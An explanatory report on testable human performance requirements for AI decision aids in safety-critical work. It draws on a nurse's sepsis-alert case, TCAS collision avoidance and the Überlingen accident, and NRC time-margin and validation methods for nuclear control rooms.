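# Human performance requirements for AI decision support in safety-critical work

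## What a human performance requirement is

A human performance requirement is a testable statement of what a person in a given role must achieve with a system, under stated conditions. Designers of cockpits and control rooms have worked to requirements about human use for decades. Human performance requirements have become more important because AI systems now advise pilots, air traffic controllers, plant operators, nurses and doctors, who are usually the safeguard against bad advice. A decision aid is a system that gives such a person information, options or a recommendation for a decision. The operator is the person who uses the decision aid while doing the work.

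Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, had to accept or reject such advice while helping out in the emergency department. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the hospital's AI system flagged a woman with very low blood pressure for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Protocol called for intravenous fluids. Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, which meant her kidneys were not keeping up and a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. Because of the alert, the charge nurse still told Hart to give the fluids, but he refused. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding volume. Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025) gives a different ending, in which the patient received a slow infusion of fluids. Neither account includes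 whether she had sepsis, so the alert may have been correct and only the treatment wrong.

The hospital would not discuss the case, but described AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement. A human made the final decision here, and a human would also have made it if Hart had obeyed and the fluid had reached the patient's lungs. Because "a human makes the final decision" is true of both outcomes, no test could show that a hospital had failed to meet it. The phrase does not specify which human decides, how long that person has, or how often they must be right.

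Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an overseer's presence does not ensure reliable oversight. They argue that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but give little attention to whether people can realistically do it at each decision. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires more than presence, because a human must be able to override the system. Being able to override the system does not ensure that a person will do so correctly and in time.

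### The profession behind the idea

Human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, is about seventy years old. Kirwan (2025), in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, traces it from Paul Fitts's list of what people and machines each do well to Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Bainbridge warned that operators who rarely step in need more training than they did before automation. In the 1990s, after a series of accidents in newly computerised cockpits, Billings held that the human must be in command, and therefore involved and informed. Parasuraman distinguished misuse of automation (over-reliance) from disuse (disengagement).

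The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), the field's largest professional association, set out its position on AI in October 2023. *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use* calls for safety-critical AI to be tested in realistic conditions with representative users. The tests must show that operators can detect the AI's deficiencies and take over in the time available, even when their vigilance is low and other tasks compete for their attention. Operation with the AI must be at least as safe as manual operation, both where the AI is reliable and where it is not. HFES also wants developers to be liable, because users often cannot know when a system is failing.

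A newer statement, HFES's *The AI Danger In the Making*, urges Congress to prohibit AI in defence, aviation, healthcare, power and transport unless it passes such tests. It also judges today's AI too unreliable for complex work on which lives depend. That judgement may soon be out of date, but the case for testing would still hold, because a better aid still makes some errors that somebody has to catch. Neither HFES statement specifies what share of errors an operator must catch, or how fast, so whoever writes the requirement for a particular job has to set those numbers.

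### The parts of a requirement

The closest thing to a form for this purpose is the template in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). Organisations use it to write down the task and its measurable outcomes, the AI's known limitations, the overseers' competence and authority, and the constraints the overseers work under. Gaube and colleagues tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other. They also warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it, which fairly describes Hart's position before the physician arrived.

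Kirwan offers 165 requirements for AI in aviation and says each must be "answerable and justifiable via evidence". Many of them concern the design of the system or the readiness of the organisation. These are useful, but people can still miss the aid's errors even when its display is uncluttered and full of explanations. A performance requirement therefore has to measure what people do. The table shows the parts of a performance requirement for a sepsis alert like Hart's. Every detail in the right-hand column is invented.

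| Part | What it settles | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Role and experience | Who must perform, and with what training | Emergency nurses with a year's experience and two hours' training on the alert |
| Task and conditions | Which decision, with what information | Start, change or withhold fluids after an alert, with the patient and the record at hand |
| Workload | What else the person is doing | Four other patients in the nurse's care |
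| Time | How long the person has | Five minutes from the alert |
| Authority | What the person may do without permission | Withhold fluids until a physician has seen the patient |
| Measure | What the testers count | Correct decisions, separately for sound and unsound recommendations |
| Threshold | What counts as a pass | 90% correct when the recommendation is sound, 80% when it is not |
| Test | How anyone would know | Simulated shifts with unannounced wrong alerts |

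Experience belongs in the first row as a condition to test, because experience alone guarantees little. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of remote ship monitoring in which experienced operators did better in high-stakes oversight. But Kirwan notes that complacency and automation bias appear in experienced and new users alike, and that training does not easily remove them.

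The entry for time needs two quantities. Time available is how long until an action is too late, and time required is how long people need to notice, decide and act. The second varies enormously with the work. Drivers of automated cars often need about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before taking over, according to research that Saghafian and colleagues review, whereas Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, observe that it can take ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis. (In nuclear control rooms the difference between the two times becomes a calculated margin.)

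Authority covers who may decide, whether the operator may reject, change or stop what the aid proposes, and what happens if the operator does nothing. One prototype in Kirwan's study proposes the order in which aircraft use a runway. If the controller does not respond within a short period, the system puts the new order into effect, so a busy controller can accept it without having read it.

The test must contain enough wrong advice to estimate precisely how often people catch it. If nurses face 10 wrong alerts and catch 8, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 44% to 97%. If they catch 80 of 100, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%. But a trial with that many planted errors makes the aid look worse than it is, and probably keeps people more alert than they would be on an ordinary shift.

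### What gets in the operator's way

Workload is the mental demand of the work relative to the person's capacity at that moment. A common measure is NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate the demands of a task. Johnsen and Park cite the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery as an accident with many alarms and high workload. They add that boredom also needs to be assessed, because an operator with little to do may be slow to handle a surprise.

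Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Kirwan reports that a lightning strike can startle a pilot badly enough to disrupt thinking for about 20 seconds. The pilot might then read the vertical speed without realizing that the aircraft is sinking, or realize it without working out how soon the aircraft will be too low. A decision aid can help. One cockpit prototype, for example, tracks the pilot's gaze and highlights the display that needs attention. But an aid can also weaken situation awareness, because people who only watch a system work gradually lose their grasp of what it is doing.

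Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself, even when the advice is wrong. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a 2023 experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which 40 clinicians diagnosed ruptured knee ligaments from MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This figure is a share of errors, so it does not measure how often the clinicians were wrong.

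The opposite failing is to ignore good advice. An intensive care nurse in California estimated to Scientific American that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false, and said colleagues had trouble trusting them. Some distrust is reasonable at that rate, but it becomes dangerous if staff respond to true alerts as wearily as they do to false ones.

The same group of people can both reject good advice and accept bad advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 test items on which the AI had low confidence. The AI's suggestion was adopted by 77.0% of participants when it was right and 61.0% when it was wrong. These rates come from hard items in a study and will not transfer to a hospital ward, but they show why a general warning to trust the AI less is a poor remedy. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) distinguishes between a person's ability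 to judge whether advice is correct and their inclination to take advice at all. A warning may reduce only the inclination, in which case people catch more errors but also reject more good advice.

HFES describes how people tend to anchor on an AI's recommendation and then look for evidence for or against it. One remedy is cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes people think for themselves, such as recording a judgement before seeing the AI's. The record is also useful to testers. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) classifies decisions by whether the person's own judgement, the AI's output and the final decision were right. Without that first judgement, a tester cannot tell whether the aid misled a nurse or the nurse would have made the same mistake alone.

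### Validating, overriding and adapting advice

Validating advice means checking whether it is right, preferably against evidence that does not come from the aid. Hart did this by examining the patient, but validation is often harder. In the main experiment of *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced silent defects. Participants often missed these defects while highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. A log showing that an operator reviewed the output is therefore weak evidence that the operator validated it.

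Overriding an aid means rejecting or reversing its output and acting on one's own judgement. This takes authority as well as insight. Hart saw the problem and refused, but the treatment changed only on the physician's order. Euronews reports that National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, wants nurses protected from discipline when they disregard automated advice. Kirwan warns that pilots and controllers could have to explain in court, after an accident, why they followed faulty advice or ignored sound advice.

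Adapting means keeping part of the advice and changing the rest. In one ending of Hart's story, a slow infusion adapts the protocol, because the patient still gets fluids but at a gentler rate, while in the other, dopamine replaces it. Adapting can require more of the operator than refusing, because they have to know which part of the recommendation is sound. A test that offers only "accept" and "reject" will not measure whether operators can adapt advice.

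### The arithmetic of joint performance

Joint performance is how well the person and the aid do together, as distinct from either alone. Unassisted performance is how well the same person does without the aid; call that accuracy h. AI reliability, r, is the share of cases in which the aid's output is correct. Let c be the probability that the person decides correctly when the aid is right, and w the probability that they decide correctly when it is wrong. Then:

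joint accuracy = r·c + (1 − r)·w

Provided c is larger than w, the aid improves on unassisted performance only if:

r > (h − w) / (c − w)

In an invented case, h is 75%, c is 85% and w is 45%, so the break-even reliability is 30/40, or 75%. With an aid that is right 90% of the time, joint accuracy is 81%. With one that is right 60% of the time, joint accuracy is 69%, and the person would do better alone. If training raises w to 60% and leaves c unchanged, the break-even reliability falls to 60%. But if the same training also makes people suspicious of good advice, so that c falls to 80%, the break-even reliability returns to 75%.

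Beating the unassisted person is also a weaker requirement than it seems, because a pair can meet it and still do worse than the aid alone. At 90% reliability the aid alone would score 90%, nine points more than the pair. The pair outperforms the aid only when people correct wrong outputs more often than they spoil right ones ((1 − r)·w > r·(1 − c)). With the original figures this happens only below 75% reliability, where the person would do better alone, so no level of reliability makes the pair better than both the person and the aid. If w rose to 60% and c stayed at 85%, the pair would outperform both at reliabilities between 60% and 80%.

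Some calculations are much more optimistic. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) takes a human who is right 80% of the time and an AI that is right 60% of the time, and multiplies their failure rates to get a combined failure rate of 8%, or 92% accuracy. In this report's terms, that sets c at 100% and w at 80%, which means that people accept every correct output and wrong ones never sway them. The paper acknowledges that the gain depends on how people respond to the AI. With c at 85% and w at 45%, accuracy with the same aid would be 69%.

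Even an aid whose errors people rarely catch can improve their accuracy if they perform poorly without it. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants who saw AI-written explanations agreed with 84.2% of correct predictions but recovered from only 16.2% of wrong ones. Accuracy ranged from 53.5% to 60.5% across the four kinds of AI support, compared with 24.6% for people working alone. Testers should still report c and w separately because, as *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) notes, overall human accuracy can stay the same while one rises and the other falls.

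The break-even formula assumes that c and w do not change with r, which is doubtful. Saghafian and colleagues describe an "automation conundrum" in which people watch automation less closely, and are less able to intervene, as it becomes more reliable. If so, w falls as r rises, and a trial with a mediocre aid will overestimate w for a good one. The formula also treats all errors as equal, but an untreated infection and a flooded lung are different harms, and a requirement can set a separate threshold for each.

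## Aircraft collision avoidance: a response required within seconds

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a decision aid that instructs pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes dangerously close. Pilots must start the manoeuvre within five seconds, at a set acceleration, even if an air traffic controller has just ordered the opposite. Airlines have flown with TCAS for more than thirty years, and radar recordings show how often pilots respond as required.

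Like users of AI, pilots who use the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) may get wrong advice and have almost no time to check it. TCAS does not use machine learning. Engineers wrote its rules by hand, and the same inputs always produce the same outputs.

The US Congress made the collision avoidance system compulsory after a Piper Cherokee flew into an Aeromexico DC-9 over Cerritos, California, in 1986. The system is the last layer of protection, for when air traffic control has already failed to keep aircraft apart (AIN, 2026).

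### From tracking to instruction

About once a second, TCAS interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, which are radios that reply automatically. The replies give each aircraft's distance and, usually, its altitude. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), published by the European air traffic management organisation, the alerts depend mainly on time. In its simplest form the calculation is:

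time to closest approach = distance / closing speed

Two jets eight nautical miles apart and closing at 960 knots have 30 seconds before they meet, while a jet and a light aircraft closing at 240 knots from the same distance have two minutes. An aircraft counts as a threat only if it is close, or soon will be, in both distance and altitude.

The first alert is a traffic advisory, announced as "Traffic, traffic", typically 20 to 48 seconds before closest approach. Pilots must not manoeuvre in response to it. They look for the other aircraft and prepare for a resolution advisory, the avoidance instruction, which typically comes 15 to 35 seconds before closest approach.

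To choose an instruction, TCAS first projects where the aircraft would be if it climbed or descended at 1,500 feet per minute, and normally picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then picks the mildest manoeuvre that provides enough separation. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew goes up and the other down. The system reassesses the situation every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse the instruction.

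### The pilot in the calculation

These projections assume that the pilot starts to respond five seconds after a first instruction and changes vertical speed with an acceleration of ¼ g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. When TCAS strengthens or reverses an instruction, it assumes a response after 2½ seconds at ⅓ g. The operating procedures set the same figures as performance requirements for pilots. European guidance translates them into a pitch change that pilots can practise, about 4° up or down from level flight at 250 knots.

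The cost of delay follows from simple mechanics. A quarter of g is about 8 feet per second squared, and 1,500 feet per minute is 25 feet per second. An aircraft in level flight therefore needs 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate, and moves 39 feet while doing so. If closest approach comes T seconds after the instruction, and T is more than 8.1:

vertical movement = 39 + 25 × (T − 8.1) feet

The table applies this to the warning times and separation targets in the EUROCONTROL guide. It assumes that both aircraft start in level flight at the same altitude and that only one of them manoeuvres.

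| Altitude | Warning time | Separation TCAS aims for | Movement with standard response | Extra delay before falling short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 ft above ground | 15 s | 300 ft | 211 ft | Already short |
| 2,350 ft above ground to 5,000 ft | 20 s | 300 ft | 336 ft | 1.4 s |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 25 s | 350 ft | 461 ft | 4.4 s |
| 10,000–20,000 ft | 30 s | 400 ft | 586 ft | 7.4 s |
| 20,000–42,000 ft | 35 s | 600 ft | 711 ft | 4.4 s |

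Each second of delay reduces the distance the aircraft moves by 25 feet. At cruising altitude, an aircraft whose pilot takes ten seconds to react instead of five moves 586 feet, just short of the target. Near the ground, one aircraft cannot reach the target alone in this geometry, so TCAS has to rely on a stronger manoeuvre or on the other aircraft moving too.

Most aircraft that receive an instruction are already climbing or descending. If an aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet per minute when the pilot hears "Level off, level off", it will rise another 236 feet with a standard response, and 33 feet more for every additional second of delay.

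A reversal leaves even less time. If a pilot climbing at 1,500 feet per minute receives an instruction to descend, the aircraft keeps climbing for 4.8 seconds even with the faster response. This helps explain why the current version of TCAS does not use its newest reversal logic in the last four seconds before closest approach.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigator, the BFU, reconstructs the events from the flight recorders.

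| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | Controller begins to order a rapid descent to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | Pilot starts down; TCAS instructs the crew to climb | TCAS instructs the crew to descend |
| 34 | | Pilot switches off the autopilot and starts down |
| 33 | Copilot points out the climb instruction | |
| 30 | Pilot pulls back; the descent stops steepening | |
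| 29 | Controller repeats the order; crew acknowledges | |
| 27 | Pilot pushes the nose down again | |
| 22 | | TCAS instructs the crew to descend faster |
| 13 | | Crew reports its TCAS descent to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the crew to climb faster | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's crew had noticed that TCAS and the controller were giving opposite instructions. When the copilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, the instructor in command answered, "He is guiding us down." The copilot asked, "Descend?" Then the controller repeated the order. The copilot had twice drawn attention to the TCAS instruction, but had the least authority to act on it because he was sitting behind the other pilots and had no official function on that flight.

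The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, ahead and to the right, when it was on their left. The controller did not know about either TCAS instruction. The Boeing's crew reported theirs 13 seconds before the collision.

The aircraft would have stayed apart if both crews had followed TCAS or if both had followed the controller. If the Tupolev's crew had responded to TCAS in the standard way, their aircraft would have been more than 700 feet above its original altitude by the time of the collision, when the Boeing was about 1,100 feet below that altitude. If the Tupolev's crew had obeyed the controller and the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet beneath it.

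The Boeing's crew did follow TCAS, but they began their descent more gently than its logic assumes, at roughly 0.1 g. They responded in about two seconds, well inside the limit, but the aircraft took 14 seconds from the instruction to reach 1,500 feet per minute, compared with 8.1 seconds in the standard response. The early start made up for much of the gentle manoeuvre, which shows why a test should measure the aircraft's movement as well as the pilot's reaction time.

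The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending against the TCAS instruction. It also found that the air navigation company had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other rested, and that the rules on TCAS, from international regulations down to the operators' procedures, were incomplete and partly contradictory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that regulators and manufacturers had interpreted the international rules differently. Four of the five people in the Tupolev's cockpit had received TCAS training, but crews can't learn from training which instruction to follow if the rules are contradictory.

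There had been a warning in January 2001, when two Japanese airliners with 677 people aboard nearly collided near Yaizu. The crew of one had followed a controller's order to descend instead of a TCAS instruction to climb, and the violent last-second manoeuvres injured 100 people. Both events also exposed a weakness in TCAS, which could not reverse its instructions when two aircraft were both descending within 100 feet of each other's altitude. Version 7.1 corrected this, and European rules have required it on new airliners since 2012 and on older ones since the end of 2015.

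### Whose instruction prevails

The Tupolev's crew disagreed about whether to follow TCAS or the controller. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation standards, now requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and forbids them to manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. European law has the same rule. The main exception is when following the advisory would endanger the aircraft. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or approaching ground take precedence over TCAS.

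Once a pilot reports a resolution advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path and is no longer responsible for separating it from the traffic that the manoeuvre affects. The controller becomes responsible again after the crew reports that the conflict is over. Pilots report the advisory by saying "TCAS RA", or "Unable, TCAS RA" if they have to refuse a controller's order. They must manoeuvre first and report when their workload allows, so for several seconds a controller may still issue orders that the pilot must disobey.

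ICAO's procedures also preserve the pilot in command's "best judgement and full authority" to choose how to avert a collision, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to follow TCAS instructions. The most workable reading is that the clause covers dangers TCAS cannot detect, such as a failing engine. Letting pilots overrule TCAS based on their own view of the traffic would bring back the ambiguity of 2002 about whether they must follow it.

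### How often pilots comply

EUROCONTROL used radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace to measure how often pilots complied with resolution advisories. The recordings cover 12 months in the late 2010s, about 9 million flight hours and 1,242 initial resolution advisories. The analysis excluded advisories that lasted less than eight seconds or required no change in vertical speed. Pilots had followed 55% of the rest correctly after eight seconds, and 54% after 12.

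The remaining 45% were not all refusals. The *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* distinguishes weak, absent, opposite and excessive responses. An excessive response still moves the aircraft away from the threat, but may move it towards a third aircraft. An opposite response can cause a collision. Slow reactions probably explain little of the shortfall. If many pilots had been only a few seconds late, the share of correct responses should have risen between eight and 12 seconds, but it did not.

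Some pilots follow the controller instead. Others believe they can see the other aircraft and judge that it will miss them. Many think the instruction is unnecessary, often with some reason. In more than two thirds of European cases, the aircraft had not yet breached the separation that controllers must maintain. Most advisories come when an aircraft is within 2,000 feet of the altitude where it is due to level off. The pilots know they are about to level off, but TCAS does not have that information. However, they do not know what the other crew will do, and the autopilot may not capture the altitude as planned.

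Pilots also respond incorrectly because they misunderstand the instruction. The older instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" always meant to reduce vertical speed, but a study of French airspace found 15 cases in 2004 and 2005 in which pilots increased it. Learmount's *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts* describes an Airbus A319 crew who responded by climbing much faster. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off". This was a better remedy than more training because the new words name the manoeuvre.

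Training still matters because pilots get little practice in service. Short-haul fleets record about one resolution advisory per 3,000 flights, so a pilot who makes 500 flights a year would meet one roughly every six years. The UK CAA's guidance, *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)*, attributes several early problems to deficient crew training. Airlines can also check each real response afterwards, using flight data and the method in IATA's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories*.

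TCAS remains useful despite imperfect compliance. In simulations for a European study, the risk of collision with its logic was 4.9% of the risk without it. But this figure is theoretical, and EUROCONTROL calls pilots' responses the most important single factor in the system's performance. The real benefit is presumably smaller if only about half of the responses are correct.

### ACAS X: optimising the instruction

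ACAS X is a family of successors to TCAS. The airliner version, ACAS Xa, gives pilots a similar set of instructions and requires the same responses, but its designers replaced TCAS's hand-written rules for choosing an instruction with a table of penalty scores that they computed in advance.

They treat an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of choices with uncertain results. The state, s, includes the time to closest approach, the aircraft's relative altitude and vertical speeds, and any instruction already in force. The possible actions, a, include a climb instruction, a descend instruction and no instruction. A collision has a very high cost, while needless alerts and reversals have lower ones. A method known as dynamic programming then finds the lowest expected cost, J, from each state:

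J(s) = minimum over a of [C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · J(s′)]

C is the immediate cost of an action, and P is the probability that state s′ comes next. P depends on the assumed pilot response, because a climb instruction changes the aircraft's path only when somebody acts on it. ACAS sXu, the version for small drones, is optimised for an automatic response within one second, whereas its designers expect a human pilot to take five to ten seconds to respond to a first instruction.

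The best advice depends partly on the pilots who will receive it. In an invented example with a single decision, a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an instruction carries a penalty of 10. If pilots always comply, and complying removes the danger, an instruction is worthwhile whenever the risk of collision exceeds 1 in 1,000. If only 55% comply, the risk has to exceed about 1 in 550. Over a longer encounter, a model that assumes slow pilots might instead favour earlier instructions.

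In flight, ACAS Xa estimates the probabilities of different positions and speeds for the aircraft, looks up the penalty assigned to each possible action, and selects the action with the lowest penalty. It does not learn during flight, and like TCAS it always gives the same output for the same inputs.

In European simulations, ACAS Xa improved safety over TCAS by 16–24% when pilots followed their instructions and by about 47% when one pilot did not. It also issued about 60% fewer resolution advisories, which might improve compliance if pilots come to see the remaining ones as justified. However, it gave pilots less time to prepare for an instruction in some encounters with aircraft that had no collision avoidance system. In these encounters, it failed to issue a traffic advisory at least five seconds before an instruction 104 times, compared with 71 times for TCAS.

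Deployment of ACAS Xa has been slow. ICAO accepted it as an alternative to TCAS in 2022 and Europe approved it in March 2025, but a month later EUROCONTROL could not say when the first equipped aircraft would fly there. The Air Current reports that after an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, recommended for the first time that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) mandate ACAS X.

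Congress has been slower to go that far. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Next-Gen Collision Avoidance Act* (2026), a January bill, would only require the FAA to produce an action plan. A March bill described by the House Transportation Committee (2026) would require ACAS Xr, a helicopter version, on civil helicopters in the airspace around the busiest airports. TCAS gives no resolution advisories within about 1,000 feet of the ground, and the NTSB objected that the House bill would only provide for a study of whether ACAS Xa could alert lower down. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reports that by 18 November 2026 the two chambers had agreed on requirements for equipment that receives other aircraft's broadcast positions, but were still negotiating over military aircraft.

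### Why pilots must follow advice they cannot check

This requirement is workable because the response is simple. The pilot changes only vertical speed, and the instruments show the range to aim for. Crews can rehearse the movement in a simulator until it needs little thought. They also know in advance that TCAS outranks the controller, so they do not have to decide which to follow when a collision may be half a minute away. Even under these favourable conditions, pilots responded correctly only 55% of the time in the European data. They would probably do worse if they had to diagnose the situation first.

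The standard response does not allow time for pilots to check the instruction, and the evidence available to them is poor. The bearing of another aircraft on the traffic display can be wrong by up to 30°. An aircraft that the pilot sees through the window may not be the one that triggered the instruction, and its crew may be about to manoeuvre in response to an instruction of their own. EUROCONTROL holds that only later analysis of the data can reliably show whether an instruction was needed.

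In the notation of the previous section, a pilot who always follows the instruction has a c of 100% and a w of zero, so joint accuracy equals the reliability of the aid. Always following it is worthwhile only if the aid is more reliable than a pilot's own judgement in those seconds, which its designers have to establish before anyone flies with it. The pilot will also follow the occasional false instruction. For example, TCAS has misidentified an aircraft's own transponder as an intruder, and pilots cannot recognise such a fault at the time.

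Overriding TCAS also puts other people at risk. When the units on two aircraft have coordinated their instructions, a pilot who does the opposite may fly into the path of a crew who are following theirs. A pilot might sometimes judge a situation better than TCAS, but the other crew cannot know when this is happening.

Even if pilots should nearly always obey a resolution advisory, one reason to keep them involved is that somebody has to notice when the manoeuvre would stall the aircraft or fly it into the ground. That is a much smaller job than validating the advisory, and pilots can do it without flying the manoeuvre by hand. Some Airbus autopilots can already carry out resolution advisories while the crew supervises, which should prevent many of the weak and opposite responses in the radar data.

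## Nuclear control rooms: time margins and tests with real crews

The operators of a nuclear plant often have many minutes to respond to a fault, whereas a pilot has seconds to obey a collision warning. The operators may therefore have time to check an aid's advice, but someone needs to work out how long the check takes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already expects this kind of calculation when a plant's safety analysis relies on a human action, and it expects real crews to confirm the result in a simulator.

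As early as 1978, some reactors relied on operators to switch over the emergency cooling by hand after a pipe broke, according to the NRC's *Item B-17*. The size of the break determined how long they had. The agency wanted a time criterion for deciding which actions operators could take and which had to be automatic. The following year, during the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the instruments did not show operators how much coolant the reactor held or that a relief valve had stuck. The NRC then asked the Human Factors Society to look for design shortcomings at other American reactors, according to HFES.

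### From safety functions to jobs

NRC reviewers work from the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711), whose third revision came out in 2012. Its twelve elements cover a plant's design, from the first study of earlier plants to the monitoring of operators once the new plant is running. The elements are guidance, so an applicant may use another method if it justifies the choice.

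Engineers start with what the plant must do to stay safe, such as removing heat from the reactor, and then decide what people do and what machines do, a step called function allocation. The options range from manual control to full automation. In between, people and automation can share a function, or automation can act when people tell it to, or act alone except in specified situations. If a pump trip requires a response within seconds, the response should probably be automatic. People get the functions that need knowledge and judgement, and sometimes others that keep them familiar with the plant or prevent boredom. They also have to notice when automation fails and take over, and the NRC wants designers to count this as part of the job.

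Task analysis then breaks each human function into steps and records the information, time, people and skills that each step needs. An instruction as short as "start pump A" can involve finding the right display, selecting the pump, checking that it is safe to start, switching it on and confirming that it runs. The analysis also covers automated aids. For an AI that diagnoses faults, designers would need to specify what evidence the crew uses to check a diagnosis and where in the control room to find it.

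At the staffing stage, the tasks are grouped into jobs. The NRC's *Standard Review Plan 18.0 Human Factors Engineering* (2016) describes how to test whether the smallest permitted crew can cope with the most demanding conditions, typically in the first hour of an event, before extra staff arrive. A crew can finish every task on time and still have no capacity to handle a further complication. An owner might propose a smaller crew because an AI will help with diagnosis, but that would leave fewer people to check the AI.

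Interface designers have to provide every alarm, display and control that the tasks require. They also have to justify any that no task requires, because clutter makes the useful ones harder to find. Written procedures must direct operators to take the actions that the safety analysis depends on. Training has to cover how the control systems and displays can fail, how to recognise a failure and how to switch to a backup.

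### Time available, time required and the margin

A credited action is one that the safety analysis assumes operators will perform. For each of these, the NRC expects the applicant to show that:

time required + margin < time available

Analysts determine the time available to operators by studying how the plant behaves. In one NRC report, they used a computer model of a reactor to calculate how much time operators would have to prevent core damage in three kinds of accident, including a pipe break that required operators to start a backup water supply by hand. Designers can sometimes give operators more time by making an alarm sound earlier. A 1997 NRC notice describes a reactor where operators had to complete more than ten manual steps to keep emergency cooling water flowing. The designers set the low-level alarm on the water tank to give operators a specified amount of time to complete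 those steps.

Analysts derive the time required from the task analysis. They estimate how long each step takes, including diagnosis, communication and any walking, using operating experience, interviews, mock-ups, software models or expert panels. A second group then checks the estimate independently. The American Nuclear Society's standard *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) covers the same work. The NRC warned that the time intervals in the 1994 edition came from tests on analogue controls and might not hold for digital ones.

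The time margin allows for error and uncertainty. One method the NRC accepts is to set the margin equal to the time needed for the slowest recovery from any single credible operator error. If the time available exceeds the time required by less than 30 minutes, reviewers look more closely, and the applicant must check the estimate by at least two methods.

Suppose a tube breaks in a steam generator and radioactive water from the reactor leaks into the steam circuit. The crew has 40 minutes to identify and isolate the damaged steam generator. The table compares a crew working alone with one that has an AI diagnosis. All the figures are invented.

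| Step | Without AI (minutes) | With AI (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the alarms | 2 | 2 |
| Diagnose the fault | 10 | – |
| Read the AI's diagnosis | – | 1 |
| Check it against the instruments | – | 4 |
| Choose the procedure | 2 | 2 |
| Isolate the steam generator | 8 | 8 |
| Confirm that it worked | 2 | 2 |
| **Time required** | **24** | **19** |
| Margin: recovery from a wrong diagnosis | 14 | 20 |
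| **Total** | **38** | **39** |

In both cases the slowest error to correct is a wrong diagnosis. The crew follows the wrong procedure for eight minutes before the plant's response reveals the mistake. A crew that made its own diagnosis already knows the evidence and needs four minutes to revise the diagnosis, while a crew that accepted the AI's diagnosis needs the full ten minutes to make its own. Both then need two minutes to choose the right procedure.

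The aid saves five minutes when it is right, but the total is a minute longer because the crew recovers more slowly when it is wrong. If a proper check took six minutes instead of four, the total would be 41 and the action would fail the test. If the crew skipped the check, the total would be 35 and the action would pass, but the crew would accept every wrong diagnosis. A time criterion alone therefore favours crews that do not check, so the requirement also needs a threshold for how many wrong diagnoses they catch. A crew that caught a wrong diagnosis during the four-minute check would finish in 29 minutes.

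### Integrated system validation

The estimates must then be confirmed in integrated system validation, in which crews respond to simulated events using the finished design, procedures and training. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) sets out a methodology for the NRC. The simulator must closely reproduce the control room, including noise, lighting and the delay before information reaches the screens.

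The test crews must resemble the crews who will run the plant. The NRC excludes members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations and crews chosen for their skill. Participants train until their performance is stable, but not on the test scenarios. The people who run the validation must not have worked on the design.

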